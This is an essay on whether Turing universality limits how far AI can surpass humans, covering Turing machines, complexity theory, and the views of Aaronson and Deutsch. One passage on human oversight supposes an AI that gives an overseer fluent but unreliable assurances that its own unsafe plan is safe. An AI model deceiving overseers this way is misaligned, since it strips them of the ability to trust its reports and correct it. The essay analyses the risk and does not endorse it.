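# Arguments from computational universality in debates about AI risk

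## What does it mean to say that a machine, or a person, can compute anything?

A computer is universal if it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. The British mathematician Alan Turing described the first such machine on paper in 1936. Phones, laptops and the data centres that run AI systems are all universal, up to the limits of their memory. People who disagree about the dangers of AI draw on this fact. The physicist David Deutsch infers from it that machines can outdo human beings only in speed and memory. Other writers start from the limits of computation, such as the fact that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop (the halting problem), and infer that nobody can check an AI for safety. Still others hope that people can supervise a superintelligence, meaning an AI much more capable than the best humans in practically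 every field, because checking work may take far less computation than doing it. All these arguments rely on a small body of theory, and whether they succeed depends largely on what that theory leaves out.

### Turing's machines

A Turing machine is an imaginary device with very few parts. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his guide to Turing's papers in *The Essential Turing* (2004), describes a scanner and an endless tape of squares, each of them blank or holding one symbol. The scanner looks at one square at a time. It can erase the symbol there, print another, move one square left or right, and change its own internal state, which Copeland likens to a dial with a finite number of positions. A table of instructions fixes what happens in each state for each symbol. Turing's first example starts on a blank tape and prints 0 1 0 1 without end, leaving an empty square after each digit. It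 needs four states:

| State | What the scanner does on a blank square | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| a | prints 0, moves right | b |
| b | moves right | c |
| c | prints 1, moves right | d |
| d | moves right | a |

That machine does the same thing forever. But its table is a string of symbols, so someone can write it on another machine's tape. Turing designed one fixed machine, the universal machine, that takes any other Turing machine's table as input and carries out the steps listed there. A new job then requires only a new table. Computer scientists call a language or device Turing-complete if it can express every computation that a universal machine can perform.

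To simulate a system is to carry out its computation step by step. Turing gave a simple example in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. A wheel with three positions clicks round to the next one every second, unless a lever holds it still. A lamp lights when the wheel is in position 3. To simulate the wheel, a computer stores its current position as a number, along with a table of what comes next. With the lever free, 1 goes to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. With the lever held, the number stays the same. Each second the computer reads the lever, looks up the next position, overwrites the old number and lights its own lamp if the new number is 3. If the wheel starts at 1 and the lever is left free for two clicks, held for one and then freed again, the stored number runs 2, 3, 3, 1, and the computer's lamp is lit for the middle two seconds, as the wheel's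 would be. The same computer can simulate a different device if it is given a different table.

The computer performs several operations of its own to imitate each click of the wheel. If it took five seconds over each lookup, it would get every position right, but its lamp would always light late. Turing allowed for this when he wrote that one digital computer can do the work of all the others "considerations of speed apart", and he added that it needs enough storage.

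### What the Church-Turing thesis covers

Turing wanted to define what a person can calculate by following a set of rules, which logicians call an effective method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Church-Turing Thesis*, an effective method has a finite number of exact instructions, produces a result after finitely many steps, and requires no equipment beyond paper and pencil and no insight or ingenuity. The Church-Turing thesis, named for Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, holds that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. Most logicians accept the thesis largely because several very different attempts to define "effective method" exactly all produced the same set of functions. They do not regard it as a theorem, because "effective method" is an informal idea.

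The Church-Turing thesis is about what a person can compute by rote, but writers on the mind often apply it more broadly. Turing proved that his universal machine can compute anything that any Turing machine can. The claim that it can also reproduce the behavior of any physical object, including a brain, is a separate claim about physics that Turing did not prove. Deutsch put it forward as a principle in 1985, and the encyclopedia entry treats it as an open empirical question.

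In arguments about AI, this gap matters more for the claim that a computer could do whatever a brain does than for the claim that a person could work through an AI's program by hand. The first claim depends on the physical principle, which may well be true but doesn't follow from any theorem of Turing's. The second doesn't depend on any thesis, because an AI that runs on a digital computer is already a list of exact instructions, which a person with enough patience could follow.

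### The man with the pencil

In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing remarked that a man with "paper, pencil, and rubber" (an eraser), if he is "subject to strict discipline", is "in effect a universal machine". Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) quote the remark in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, which argues that no program can reliably keep a superintelligence from doing harm. The man's universality comes mostly from the paper, pencil, eraser and discipline, rather than from his own abilities.

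Turing explained the discipline two years later. The human computer (in his day a "computer" was a clerk who did sums) follows a book of rules and has "no authority to deviate from them in any detail". He may not skip a step that looks pointless or stop when the answer looks obvious, and he must not make mistakes. In a 1945 design document Turing had already written that such clerks work "without understanding". The discipline therefore removes everything that distinguishes one clerk from another. Each clerk only looks at a symbol, finds the matching rule and writes down what the rule prescribes, so a clerk who has never heard of chess can carry out a chess program.

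The paper serves as memory. A person can hold very little in mind, and most programs need to store far more. Unlimited paper removes this limit, because the clerk only has to remember which rule comes next and where to look. The universal computer is therefore the clerk together with the rule book and the endless paper, assuming the clerk never gets bored or dies. Turing knew that such a clerk would be slow. He expected the ACE, an electronic computer he was designing in the 1940s, to do the work of about 10,000 human computers. At that rate, a clerk working forty hours a week would need nearly five years to do what the ACE could do in an hour, and any modern phone is far faster than the ACE.

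### Finite memory

Strictly speaking, nothing physical is universal without unlimited paper. A device with finite memory has a finite number of possible states, and computer scientists call it a finite automaton. If it runs by fixed rules and without new input, it must eventually return to a state it has been in before, and from then on it repeats itself forever. A Turing machine can run forever without repeating itself because its tape is endless.

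niplav (2024), a pseudonymous blogger, turns this against the common saying that humans are Turing machines. Brains are finite, so by this count they are finite automata, and so is every computer ever built. People who defend the saying, niplav observes, tend to fall back on a weaker claim: a person could execute any algorithm given enough time, pen and paper. niplav grants the weaker claim and doubts that it is worth much. In sufficiently contrived surroundings a tulip could execute arbitrary programs too, by growing in the right directions and knocking the right things over. niplav thinks that the tulip differs from the human only in degree. The degree is large, though. The clerk needs one standing order, to follow the book, whatever the book contains, while the tulip's surroundings would have to do nearly all of the computing.

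No real machine has an endless tape, but the idea is useful because it lets people reason about a program without asking each time how much memory the machine has. For example, a program that checks whether the brackets in a formula match has to count how many are open, and on any real computer that count will overflow at some enormous depth of nesting. The program is still correct, and it will run unchanged on a machine with more memory. Describing a real computer as a finite table of states is accurate but nearly useless by comparison. Turing estimated that the Manchester computer of 1950 had about 10^50,000 states, far too many to write out.

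People go wrong when they forget to put the limits back. Turing accounted for them one page before his remark about the man and his pencil, where he estimated how many steps a real machine could ever take. He assumed that light must travel at least a centimetre between steps and that nobody will wait more than a hundred years for an answer, which gave him about 10^20 steps. Today's largest supercomputers, with vast numbers of tiny circuits working in parallel, take that many steps in a couple of minutes, but many problems need so many steps that the improvement hardly matters.

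### Possible, and at what cost

Computability theory studies whether there is a program that solves a given problem, while complexity theory studies how much time and memory the solution needs as the problem grows. A problem that is clearly computable can still need a great deal of time or memory. For example, the truth-table test in elementary logic checks whether a formula is true under every assignment of true and false to its variables. It is a model effective method, simple enough for a child to carry out, but it needs a row for every assignment, so a formula with 30 variables needs more than a billion rows.

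Cost grows polynomially when it stays below some fixed power of the size n of the problem, such as n². It grows exponentially when n sits in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ. For a computer that performs a billion steps a second, the difference looks like this:

| n | Time for n² steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | under a millionth of a second | a thousandth of a second |
| 50 | 2.5 millionths of a second | 13 days |
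| 100 | 10 millionths of a second | 40 trillion years |
| 1,000 | a thousandth of a second | about 3 × 10^284 years |

Faster hardware hardly helps with the right-hand column. Adding one to n doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster can only handle an n ten larger. Complexity theorists therefore use a rough rule that treats polynomial time as feasible and exponential time as intractable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that an algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would in practice beat one taking n^10,000, but adds that the rule has matched experience so often that theorists became comfortable with it.

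Aaronson's essay also shows that computability alone settles little about minds. Suppose that two people never exchange more than 10^20 bits before one of them judges the other to be conscious. A table could list every conversation within that limit, each with the reply that a particular person would give next. The table is finite, so a computer that only looked up replies could converse exactly like that person, and no theorem about uncomputable problems rules this out. But the table would be far too big to fit inside the observed universe. Anyone arguing that machines can or cannot talk like people therefore has to consider how much time and memory the computation would need.

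Three classes of yes-or-no problem recur in these debates. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows polynomially with the size of the input. NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however hard it is to find. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

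Sudoku on ever larger grids is in NP because a proposed solution can be checked quickly by going through the rows, columns and boxes. Deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols is also in NP. Such a proof can be checked line by line, while blind search for a proof of 1,000 binary symbols means trying up to 2^1,000 strings. A typical PSPACE problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. A program can explore one line of play at a time and reuse the same memory for the next.

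P is contained in NP, and NP is contained in PSPACE. As of 28 November 2026, whether P equals NP was still an open question, though most computer scientists believed the two differ, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). That same week, OpenAI and Anthropic had published proofs that settled a closely related mathematical question. Even a proof that P equals NP might be useless in practice, because a polynomial-time algorithm could still take n^10,000 steps, to use Aaronson's example.

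These classes describe the worst case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computational Complexity Theory* defines worst-case time as the largest number of steps that a program needs on any input of a given size. Typical-case time is the number of steps it needs on the inputs that people meet in practice, and it can be far lower. Engineers routinely solve large instances of scheduling and circuit-checking problems that are among the hardest in NP, because the instances they face are rarely the hard ones. Cryptographers need problems that are hard in typical cases, because a cipher that was hard to break only in rare cases would not be secure. A proof that some task of checking an AI is intractable in the worst case therefore does not establish how hard it is to check a particular AI that somebody has built.

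### Three senses of "in principle"

Can a person, in principle, do whatever a chess engine does? Turing noted in 1948 that people could already play chess against a "paper machine", which was a person following written rules. He said it felt like matching wits with something alive.

Whether a person can compute a chess engine's move depends on what "can" means. If it means that some program produces the move and a person could follow it, the answer is yes, because a clerk with the engine's code and enough paper would arrive at the same move. If it means that the person could do this with the time, memory and attention available, the answer is no. Suppose the engine examines ten million positions a second and the clerk needs a minute for each. The clerk would need nineteen years of nonstop work to reproduce one second of the engine's search. If "can" means that the person understands the move,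 executing the code is neither necessary nor sufficient. A grandmaster might see in a minute why the move is right without executing any of the code, and the clerk could finish the nineteen years with the right move and no idea why it is right.

Arguments about AI often shift from one of these meanings to another. A writer shows that a person could execute any program and concludes that a person could understand any machine, or shows that no program settles every case and concludes that checking the case at hand is impractical.

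## Does universality limit how far an AI can surpass a human?

People who fear superintelligence often compare the gap between it and humans to the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are clever and strong, but their survival depends on human decisions they cannot understand, such as where to build a road or whether to pay for a nature reserve. If an AI surpassed humans by as much, it could carry out plans that nobody could understand or stop. Aaronson (2008), in *The Singularity Is Far*, instead mentions dogs, mice, fish and snails, and Deutsch mentions ants.

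People who draw the chimpanzee comparison usually fear both that humans could never understand such an AI, however long they tried, and that humans would lose to it. But humans could lose to an AI they could eventually understand, just as a club chess player who loses to a grandmaster may understand every move by the next morning. The ceiling argument against the comparison is much more relevant to whether humans could understand the AI than to whether they would lose to it.

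### The argument step by step

Aaronson was responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had forecast that people would be able to upload their brains to computers by about 2045. Aaronson accepted that superintelligent AI was compatible with the laws of physics, but he found it hard to believe that future AIs would be as far beyond human comprehension as humans are beyond a dog's. He explained why with an analogy from computer science. A Turing machine can check whether the brackets match in formulas of every length, but a finite automaton cannot, because its memory is fixed. There is no third device as far above the Turing machine as the Turing machine is above the finite automaton, though someone who had just learned about the first two might expect one. "There is a ceiling to computational expressive power," Aaronson wrote. Past a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other,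 some more slowly than others.

Deutsch reached a similar view by thinking about brains. In the 2022 podcast episode *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he expected AIs to be no more fundamentally intelligent than people, and Deutsch gave a hardware argument and a software argument. For hardware, he said that the brain is Turing-complete, so people can run any program and are limited only by speed and memory, which technology can raise to the level of any other being in the universe. The software argument is separate and depends on his theory that people are universal explainers, able to create and understand any explanation that anyone could understand.

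Others describe universality as a jump that humans made and chimpanzees did not, with no higher jump left to make. On this view, a superintelligence might solve in an afternoon what would take humanity centuries, but humanity would eventually solve every problem the superintelligence could.

Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any program.
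2. An AI running on a digital computer is a program.
3. No machine that anyone could build computes anything that a universal machine cannot.
4. So a person and an AI can compute exactly the same functions, and any advantage in the AI's hardware is an advantage in speed or memory.
5. Advantages in speed and memory are matters of degree, and people can make them up by taking longer or by adding hardware of their own.
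6. So no AI can stand to people as people stand to chimpanzees.

Steps 1 to 4 are sound, assuming that physics allows no machine that can compute more than Turing's. Logicians have described more powerful machines, such as one with an oracle that answers every halting question correctly, but nobody knows how to build one. Quantum computers are much faster than ordinary computers at some problems, but they compute the same functions, where a function is a rule that assigns an output to each input. A language model computes a function from a text and some random numbers to the next piece of text, and Turing's clerk could compute it too.

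Universality does limit what a superintelligence could be, because people with a copy of an AI's program and unlimited time and paper could reproduce any answer it gives. Step 5 is much weaker, because there time and paper are limited.

### The price of following along

Suppose a language model uses 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that fix its behaviour. To produce one word-piece (a short word or a fragment of a longer one), it performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 × 10^11 operations. A person doing one operation every second, without sleeping, would need more than 6,000 years, which is longer than the time since the Sumerians invented writing.

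One operation a second overestimates the clerk's speed, since the clerk also has to find the numbers. At 500 to a page, the parameters fill 200 million pages, and the clerk needs every page for every word-piece. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one operation a second, and lost no time passing sheets around, they could produce a word-piece every 25 seconds, while a single server produces dozens every second.

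Nobody who uses the ceiling argument proposes to oversee AI by hand simulation. Aaronson imagined something much kinder to people: a mind that works as a human mind does, at ten thousand times the speed. He granted that such a person would be impressive. But he thought that people would still be able to understand history by playing it in "extreme slow motion". The speed-up looks like this:

| Time that passes for the machine | Time a person needs for the same thinking |
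|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 1 minute | 1 week |
| 1 hour | 14 months |
| 1 day | 27 years |
| 1 year | 10,000 years |

The figures in the right-hand column are for a person who works without stopping. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year would need 120 years to match one day of the machine's work.

Following a machine's thoughts in slow motion works well if the machine has stopped. If it is still running, a person who follows its thoughts around the clock for a year will cover only the first 53 minutes. The machine will then be almost a year ahead, and the gap will keep growing. Humans can understand every part of the record in the sense that somebody could eventually get through it, but nearly all of it will go unread.

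### Contests against a clock

Suppose two equally skilled people play chess, and one has a minute for each move while the other has a week. Chess is a finite game, so either could work out perfect play with unlimited time and paper. That doesn't help the player with a minute, who can't use a move found after the minute is up.

In real conflicts the slower side has a further handicap, because the problem changes while it works. Suppose an attacker ten thousand times faster than a human is looking for flaws in a bank's software, and the bank's engineers need a week to write and install each repair. During that week the attacker has the equivalent of more than 190 years to look for the next flaw, including any that the repair introduces. The engineers can't catch up later by working longer, because the problem will have changed by then. A mathematical proof, by contrast, stays the same while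 people read it, so a reader who needs five years to understand it loses only that time.

Even if the chimpanzee comparison fails as a claim about understanding, it can therefore still hold as a claim about power. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) assert that AI has no ceiling at the human level. They cite programs for the board game Go, which they say went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. This is compatible with Aaronson's ceiling, which limits the functions a machine can compute at all. Go is finite, so a person with unlimited paper could also compute a perfect game. Bensinger and colleagues are describing how well a machine does in the time it has, which is what matters to anyone who has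 to play against it.

### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) used an example about speed to answer the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubted that "superintelligence" was a coherent idea. Aaronson imagined an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days after that. He then added sped-up versions of other great minds, each able to work with thousands of copies of itself. He expected these AIs to become the dominant intellectual force on Earth, leaving the original humans little to do except understand and implement what the AIs produced. He now thought that the AIs would outclass people in a way that was not exactly like the way people outclass chimpanzees, "but not exactly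 unlike it either".

In 2008 he had imagined a speed-up ten times larger and treated it as a reason to doubt the animal comparison. He was applying the same theory of computation to a different question. In 2008 he asked whether people could follow what fast minds had done, while in 2022 he asked who would be in charge.

Pinker objected that multiplying speed by a constant helps little when a search grows exponentially. If the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, a thousandfold speed-up makes little difference, and what matters is knowing where to look. Aaronson replied that his example already accounted for this, because his AI starts out exactly as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts and is then sped up. Aaronson seems right, at least about discoveries that Einstein did make, since ten years of his thinking takes less than four days at a thousand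 times the speed, however many theories he had to search through. Pinker's point has more force for whatever Einstein would have attempted next, which might be so much harder that even a thousand years of thinking would make little progress.

He also pointed out that thinking faster would not speed up particle accelerators or clinical trials, so faster scientists would still have to wait for results. This is a real limit, and it protects people wherever progress depends on slow experiments, though less so where the evidence already exists. Mateus Araújo, commenting on the exchange, noted that the physics behind special relativity was in place by 1862, so a fast enough thinker could have developed the theory 43 years earlier.

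In another comment, the computer scientist Ernest Davis imagined instead speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected both relativity and atomic theory, and expected the result to be thousands of mediocre papers. He meant this as a reason to doubt that speed has much to do with genius, but it also exposes a gap in the ceiling argument. Two brains with the same speed and memory can still differ enormously in what they achieve because they go about their work differently, and in a computer that difference lies in the program.

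The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Deutsch conceded in his interview with Patel that many instances of it could not be solved within the age of the universe. A program that tries every route for 30 cities, at a billion routes a second, needs about 140 trillion years. A computer a thousand times faster would still need 140 billion years, about ten times the age of the universe. Yet in 2006 mathematicians proved which tour of 85,900 points was the shortest, using a program that rules out vast families of routes at once. It is correct to say that the two programs differ "only in speed", but the difference comes from their methods, and faster chips would not close it.

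In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson described a superintelligence that would surpass John von Neumann as far as von Neumann surpassed an average person, in understanding and insight rather than just memory or calculating speed. Pinker compared this to imagining Superman, whom people can describe but will never meet. Aaronson replied that the width of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs, and the need to carry it around had limited its size during evolution, and that our ancestors got no benefit from being good at algebraic number theory. It would therefore be odd if evolution had stopped close to the best that physics allows. He didn't estimate how far humans are from that limit. The ceiling argument doesn't provide an estimate either, because it only establishes which functions people can compute, not how efficiently they compute them.

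### What Aaronson thinks now

In 2008 Aaronson guessed that human-level AI would take many more centuries, or even millennia. In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), he took back a similar remark he had made in 2009 to the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He had thought he was being as uncertain as possible about the future, but he had asked for proof only from people who predicted dramatic change, so in practice he had assumed that nothing much would happen.

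By May 2026 Aaronson was using the word "ceiling" against the sceptics. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson, 2026), he asked those who still expected AI to stall in mathematics what exactly the ceiling would be, and why. He suggested that they would need something like the theory of Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, who hold that tiny structures in brain cells exploit uncomputable physics. If that theory were true, the ceiling argument would fail at its first step, because people could do things that no computer can. In September, he wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) that the Singularity had already started, though very unevenly, and that he didn't expect ever again to prove a theorem because anybody needed him to. He added that Yudkowsky had been right, and he himself wrong, about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes.

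Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that, two months later, someone at a dinner asked him whether an AI proof of the hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, was still several years away. He advised against being sure of such things anymore. The next morning he woke to the news that Anthropic's models had proved it.

This is consistent with what he wrote about expressive power. A clerk searching blindly would eventually have found the same proofs, but only long after the last star burned out. The limit on what can be computed had no effect on who proved the theorems.

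Aaronson's picture of slow motion has held up better than his forecast. In early November an AI proved a conjecture about quantum computing that he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Aaronson (2026) accepted the proof before he understood it, because a computer and other experts had checked it, and he wondered when, if ever, people would have time to digest all the new results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) argued for keeping human understanding at the centre of mathematics, since people who grasped the ideas in OpenAI's 372 new papers could find uses for them. Grasping those ideas takes years of expert attention, which the in-principle argument does not account for.

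### Universality is cheap

The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway in 1970, is a grid of squares, each either alive or dead. At each tick, a live square with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and a dead square with exactly three comes alive. All other squares die or stay dead. With the right starting pattern, an unlimited grid can run any program. niplav cites the Game of Life in support of the tulip example.

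The ceiling argument can also be made with the Game of Life grid in the person's place. The grid can run any program, given enough squares and ticks. If brains are computers, as Deutsch holds, then people and the grid can compute the same functions, and people's advantages over it are only in speed and memory. By the same reasoning, no human could surpass the Game of Life in kind. That may be true in some sense, but it is not a reason to trust the grid to supervise a bank.

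Deutsch's remarks about apes raise the same difficulty. He told Patel that an ape's brain could run a human mind, though installing it would require intricate changes to the neurons. He allowed that apes have much less memory than people, but said people don't use all of theirs at once. If he is right, the hardware half of his argument puts chimpanzees and people under the same ceiling. People still decide what happens to chimpanzees, so a shared ceiling is compatible with the relation that step 6 is supposed to rule out.

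Defenders of the argument can answer that they meant more than the hardware alone. A person will follow a rule book, which a chimpanzee won't do. People also learn and write programs for themselves, while the Game of Life does nothing useful until somebody lays out the starting pattern. niplav has some sympathy with this answer and suspects that people may have a kind of generality, much weaker than Turing-completeness, that other physical systems lack or have less of, but knows of no definition of it.

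This answer is reasonable, but it gives up the original argument. If people are set apart by how they acquire and improve their programs, the theorems about universal machines no longer support the claim that there is no higher level to reach, because those theorems also apply to the tulip. Someone would have to show separately that the human way of learning is the best possible, or that every other way differs from it only by a factor that people can compensate for.

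### Borrowing the machine's speed

Deutsch's reply to the calculations about time is that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use "that very computer or that very technology" to make their own thinking just as fast. Patel doubted that anyone could expand human speed and memory so easily, then turned to software.

Deutsch's reply has more merit than that, because people could in principle use the same fast hardware as AIs. They have been extending their brains with tools since they began to write, and auditors now use computers to add up a bank's accounts. Deutsch also answered those who think that brains contain special equipment, for example for love or mathematical insight. Such equipment is a part of the brain that exchanges electrical and chemical signals with its neighbours, so an artificial device that computed the right signals could replace it,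 and the rest of the brain would work as before. If that works for one part, it should in principle work for all of them, and then a whole person could run on the same chips as the AI. Sped up like Aaronson's Einstein, that person could oversee the AI without a hardware disadvantage, and the table of seconds and centuries would no longer apply.

The reply is about what technology could eventually do, but the order of events matters. AIs already outperform people at many kinds of work, and nobody has yet run a human mind on a chip. Until human minds can be sped up too, fast AIs will have slower human overseers.

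Until then, people can only work alongside fast machines, and the person's speed limits how fast the two can work together. Suppose a person has to do one percent of the steps in a task at ordinary human speed, and a machine ten thousand times faster does the rest. Together they finish about 99 times faster than the person would alone, but take about a hundred times as long as the machine would alone. Computer engineers call this effect Amdahl's law. To stay within a factor of two of the machine's time, the person would have to cut their share to one step in ten thousand. Whether the person would still be overseeing the task depends on which steps they keep.

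How much a borrowed computer helps an overseer also depends on the program it runs. Deutsch speaks of using the same computer as the AI, and that computer can run any program. A program that people already have good reason to trust, such as a spreadsheet or a proof checker, would help the overseer, but only with what that program can do. To match the AI's ability as well as its speed, the overseer would have to run the AI or something very like it.

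Suppose the added machine is the AI whose conduct is in question. The overseer asks it whether its plan is safe and quickly gets a fluent, well-argued reply. The reply is useful if the AI is honest and competent, but otherwise the same fault that made the plan unsafe may also make the reply unreliable. Running the AI ten times faster produces ten times as many replies but gives the overseer no new reason to believe them. The overseer needs independent evidence, either from a check that a slow person can carry out or from a second machine that doesn't share the first one's faults.

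## Can a human understand anything that an AI understands?

Given enough time and paper, Turing's clerk can reproduce any answer an AI gives without knowing what it means. The philosopher John Searle illustrated this in 1980 with a thought experiment now known as the Chinese room. A man who reads no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He finds the shapes in his book, follows the rules for them and passes out other shapes, which are good answers in Chinese. He could do this for years without learning what any of the questions meant.

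Searle concluded from his Chinese room argument that no computer understands anything just by running a program, and philosophers still argue about that. A common reply is that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and that the whole system may understand Chinese. But even on this view the man himself doesn't understand Chinese, and a person who simulated an AI by hand would be in the same position.

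A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum discussion, says they knew enough arithmetic in kindergarten to learn the rules of Boolean logic, the algebra of true and false that computer circuits carry out. In that sense, they could have carried out any computation. But they would not have known what the rules were for, could not have worked out a forgotten rule again, and might not have noticed that it was missing.

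People can also understand things that they can't compute. Another commenter mentions the Ackermann function, which takes two whole numbers and grows very fast. A(4,2) has 19,729 digits, and A(5,5) has too many to fit in the universe. Yet anyone can work out its last digit. A(5,5) is a tower of twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) minus 3. Every such tower with three or more twos ends in 6, so A(5,5) ends in 3.

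The difference between executing and understanding is already a practical problem. Engineers can read every parameter of a language model they have built, but Beisbart (2026) notes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that many AI systems still count as opaque. Philosophers are still working out when people are justified in believing the outputs of such systems.

### Universal explainers

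Deutsch agrees that following a program is different from understanding. In a 2022 interview with the Dutch research organisation TNO, *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI*, he said that a chess program that beats the world champion can't write a book about how it won, because "it doesn't know what it's done". So Turing's theory alone is not enough to support his claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that can be understood.

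Deutsch uses "explanation" to mean an account of what exists and why it behaves as it does. Good explanations are hard to alter without ruining them, as Physics Today's review of *The Beginning of Infinity* summarises his view. His example is the seasons. The Greeks said that winter comes when the goddess Persephone has to return to the underworld, but a story about other gods with other motives would account for winter equally well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, and nobody can change the tilt in that explanation without also changing what it implies about the length of days, the height of the sun and the opposite seasons in Australia.

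The argument starts from the fact that a person with pencil and paper can run any program. Deutsch adds that thinking is a form of computation, so understanding something amounts to running some program. He then claims that people can create the knowledge such a program needs by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, and that this ability lets them explain anything that can be explained. Finally, he claims that a being either has this ability in full or lacks it entirely.

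Turing's theory supports only the starting point. The claim that thinking is computation depends on Deutsch's separate principle about physics, and the claim about creating knowledge goes further still. Deep Dish's *Book Review*, a sympathetic essay on the book, points out that a hacked Game Boy can also run any program but doesn't write poetry. Deutsch made much the same point to Steven Pinker in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. He said that a universal machine can be programmed to speak any language, but that the knowledge isn't built in and creating it is the hard part.

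Computational universality is comparable to the ability to type. Anyone with a keyboard can type any novel that will ever exist, because a novel is a string of characters, but that doesn't mean anyone can write one. Deutsch thinks that people differ from the Game Boy because they can find the right strings as well as type them. He draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that all knowledge grows through conjecture and criticism. If Popper is right, no subject needs a method that people lack. But a method that applies to every problem may still fail to solve some. Deutsch told Pinker that he might return from a year's work on a physics problem with a solution, without one, or with the view that it is insoluble.

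Deutsch was more cautious about the all-or-nothing claim than many of his readers. In a passage quoted in the forum discussion, he calls it a "guess" that every AI would be a general-purpose explainer. He allows that there could be levels between AI and universal explainers, and only "tentatively" assumes that there are none. His evidence comes from a single species, humans, in which the relevant abilities seem to have arrived together.

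Patel challenged Deutsch on this with the example of a cat that has never seen another animal open a door by its handle, but climbs onto a counter and jumps onto the handle, as if testing a theory. If cats have limited creativity, Patel argued, people's creativity could also be limited, but with a higher limit. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes supply a very sophisticated program for moving through unfamiliar places, just as a wolf's genes let it chase a rabbit through trees it has never seen. He said that a dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself, because it has no idea of making things temporarily worse to get free, and that no animal tells stories.

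The reply explains the cat's behaviour without crediting the cat with creativity. But it leaves Deutsch with no independent way to recognise creativity, since a sceptic could also describe human inventions as the output of a sophisticated inherited program.

### Whether the claim covers today's AI

Deutsch applies his claim to a future AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he would regard as a person. *The Beginning of Infinity* uses "AI" in that sense, so his remark that every AI is an explainer is not about chatbots. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch wrote that all computer programs to date "have no idea what they are doing or why". He argued that programmers have improved chess engines by increasingly narrowing their search to moves likely to reach a fixed goal, whereas an AGI could decide to stop playing or invent a different game.

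When TNO's interviewer objected that AI had discovered new antibiotics, Deutsch answered that the software had probably matched chemical properties with properties of bacteria, which he didn't count as explanatory knowledge. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* lists several points from a talk with Deutsch and Siskin, one of which is that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. On 30 July 2026 Deutsch was the speaker at a discussion called "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence", part of the series *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence*, which the Oxford physicist Shivaji Sondhi directs. The title suggests that Deutsch still thought large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind chatbots, fell short.

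Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

Aaronson recounts that Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which makes it harder to believe that these systems only rearrange what people put into them. Deutsch could answer that Bernhard Riemann chose that problem in 1859, and that choosing problems is part of the test. Deep Dish had already complained that Deutsch's admirers dismiss each new AI achievement as not real creativity, so that human creativity "runs and hides in ever-narrowing gaps". That complaint is now stronger, because a definition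 of creativity that nobody can apply in advance can be made to fit anything AI does.

But if Deutsch is right that today's AI explains nothing, then people can understand everything it understands, because it understands nothing in that sense. They may still be baffled by what it does. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, including the kings. In some of these positions, the winning side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate. Grandmasters can't explain the purpose of most of these moves, and no one thinks the program that computed them could either.

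This matters for people who use Deutsch's idea to dismiss the risk from AI. The forum essay *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments …* compares the hope that minds will appear in large models to the old belief that maggots arise from meat, arguing that only persons create new explanations. That may be a good reason to deny that a language model is a person, but it is not a good reason to think the model can't defeat people at something that matters to them, since the chess tables defeat everyone.

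### Concepts that may be closed to human minds

The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The philosopher Colin McGinn gave a more precise version of this idea in 1989. He called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. He thought humans were cognitively closed to whatever links the brain to consciousness. People know their experiences through introspection and their brains through the senses, and he argued that neither could produce a concept that joins the two. He also thought the link was natural and that a different kind of mind might find it simple.

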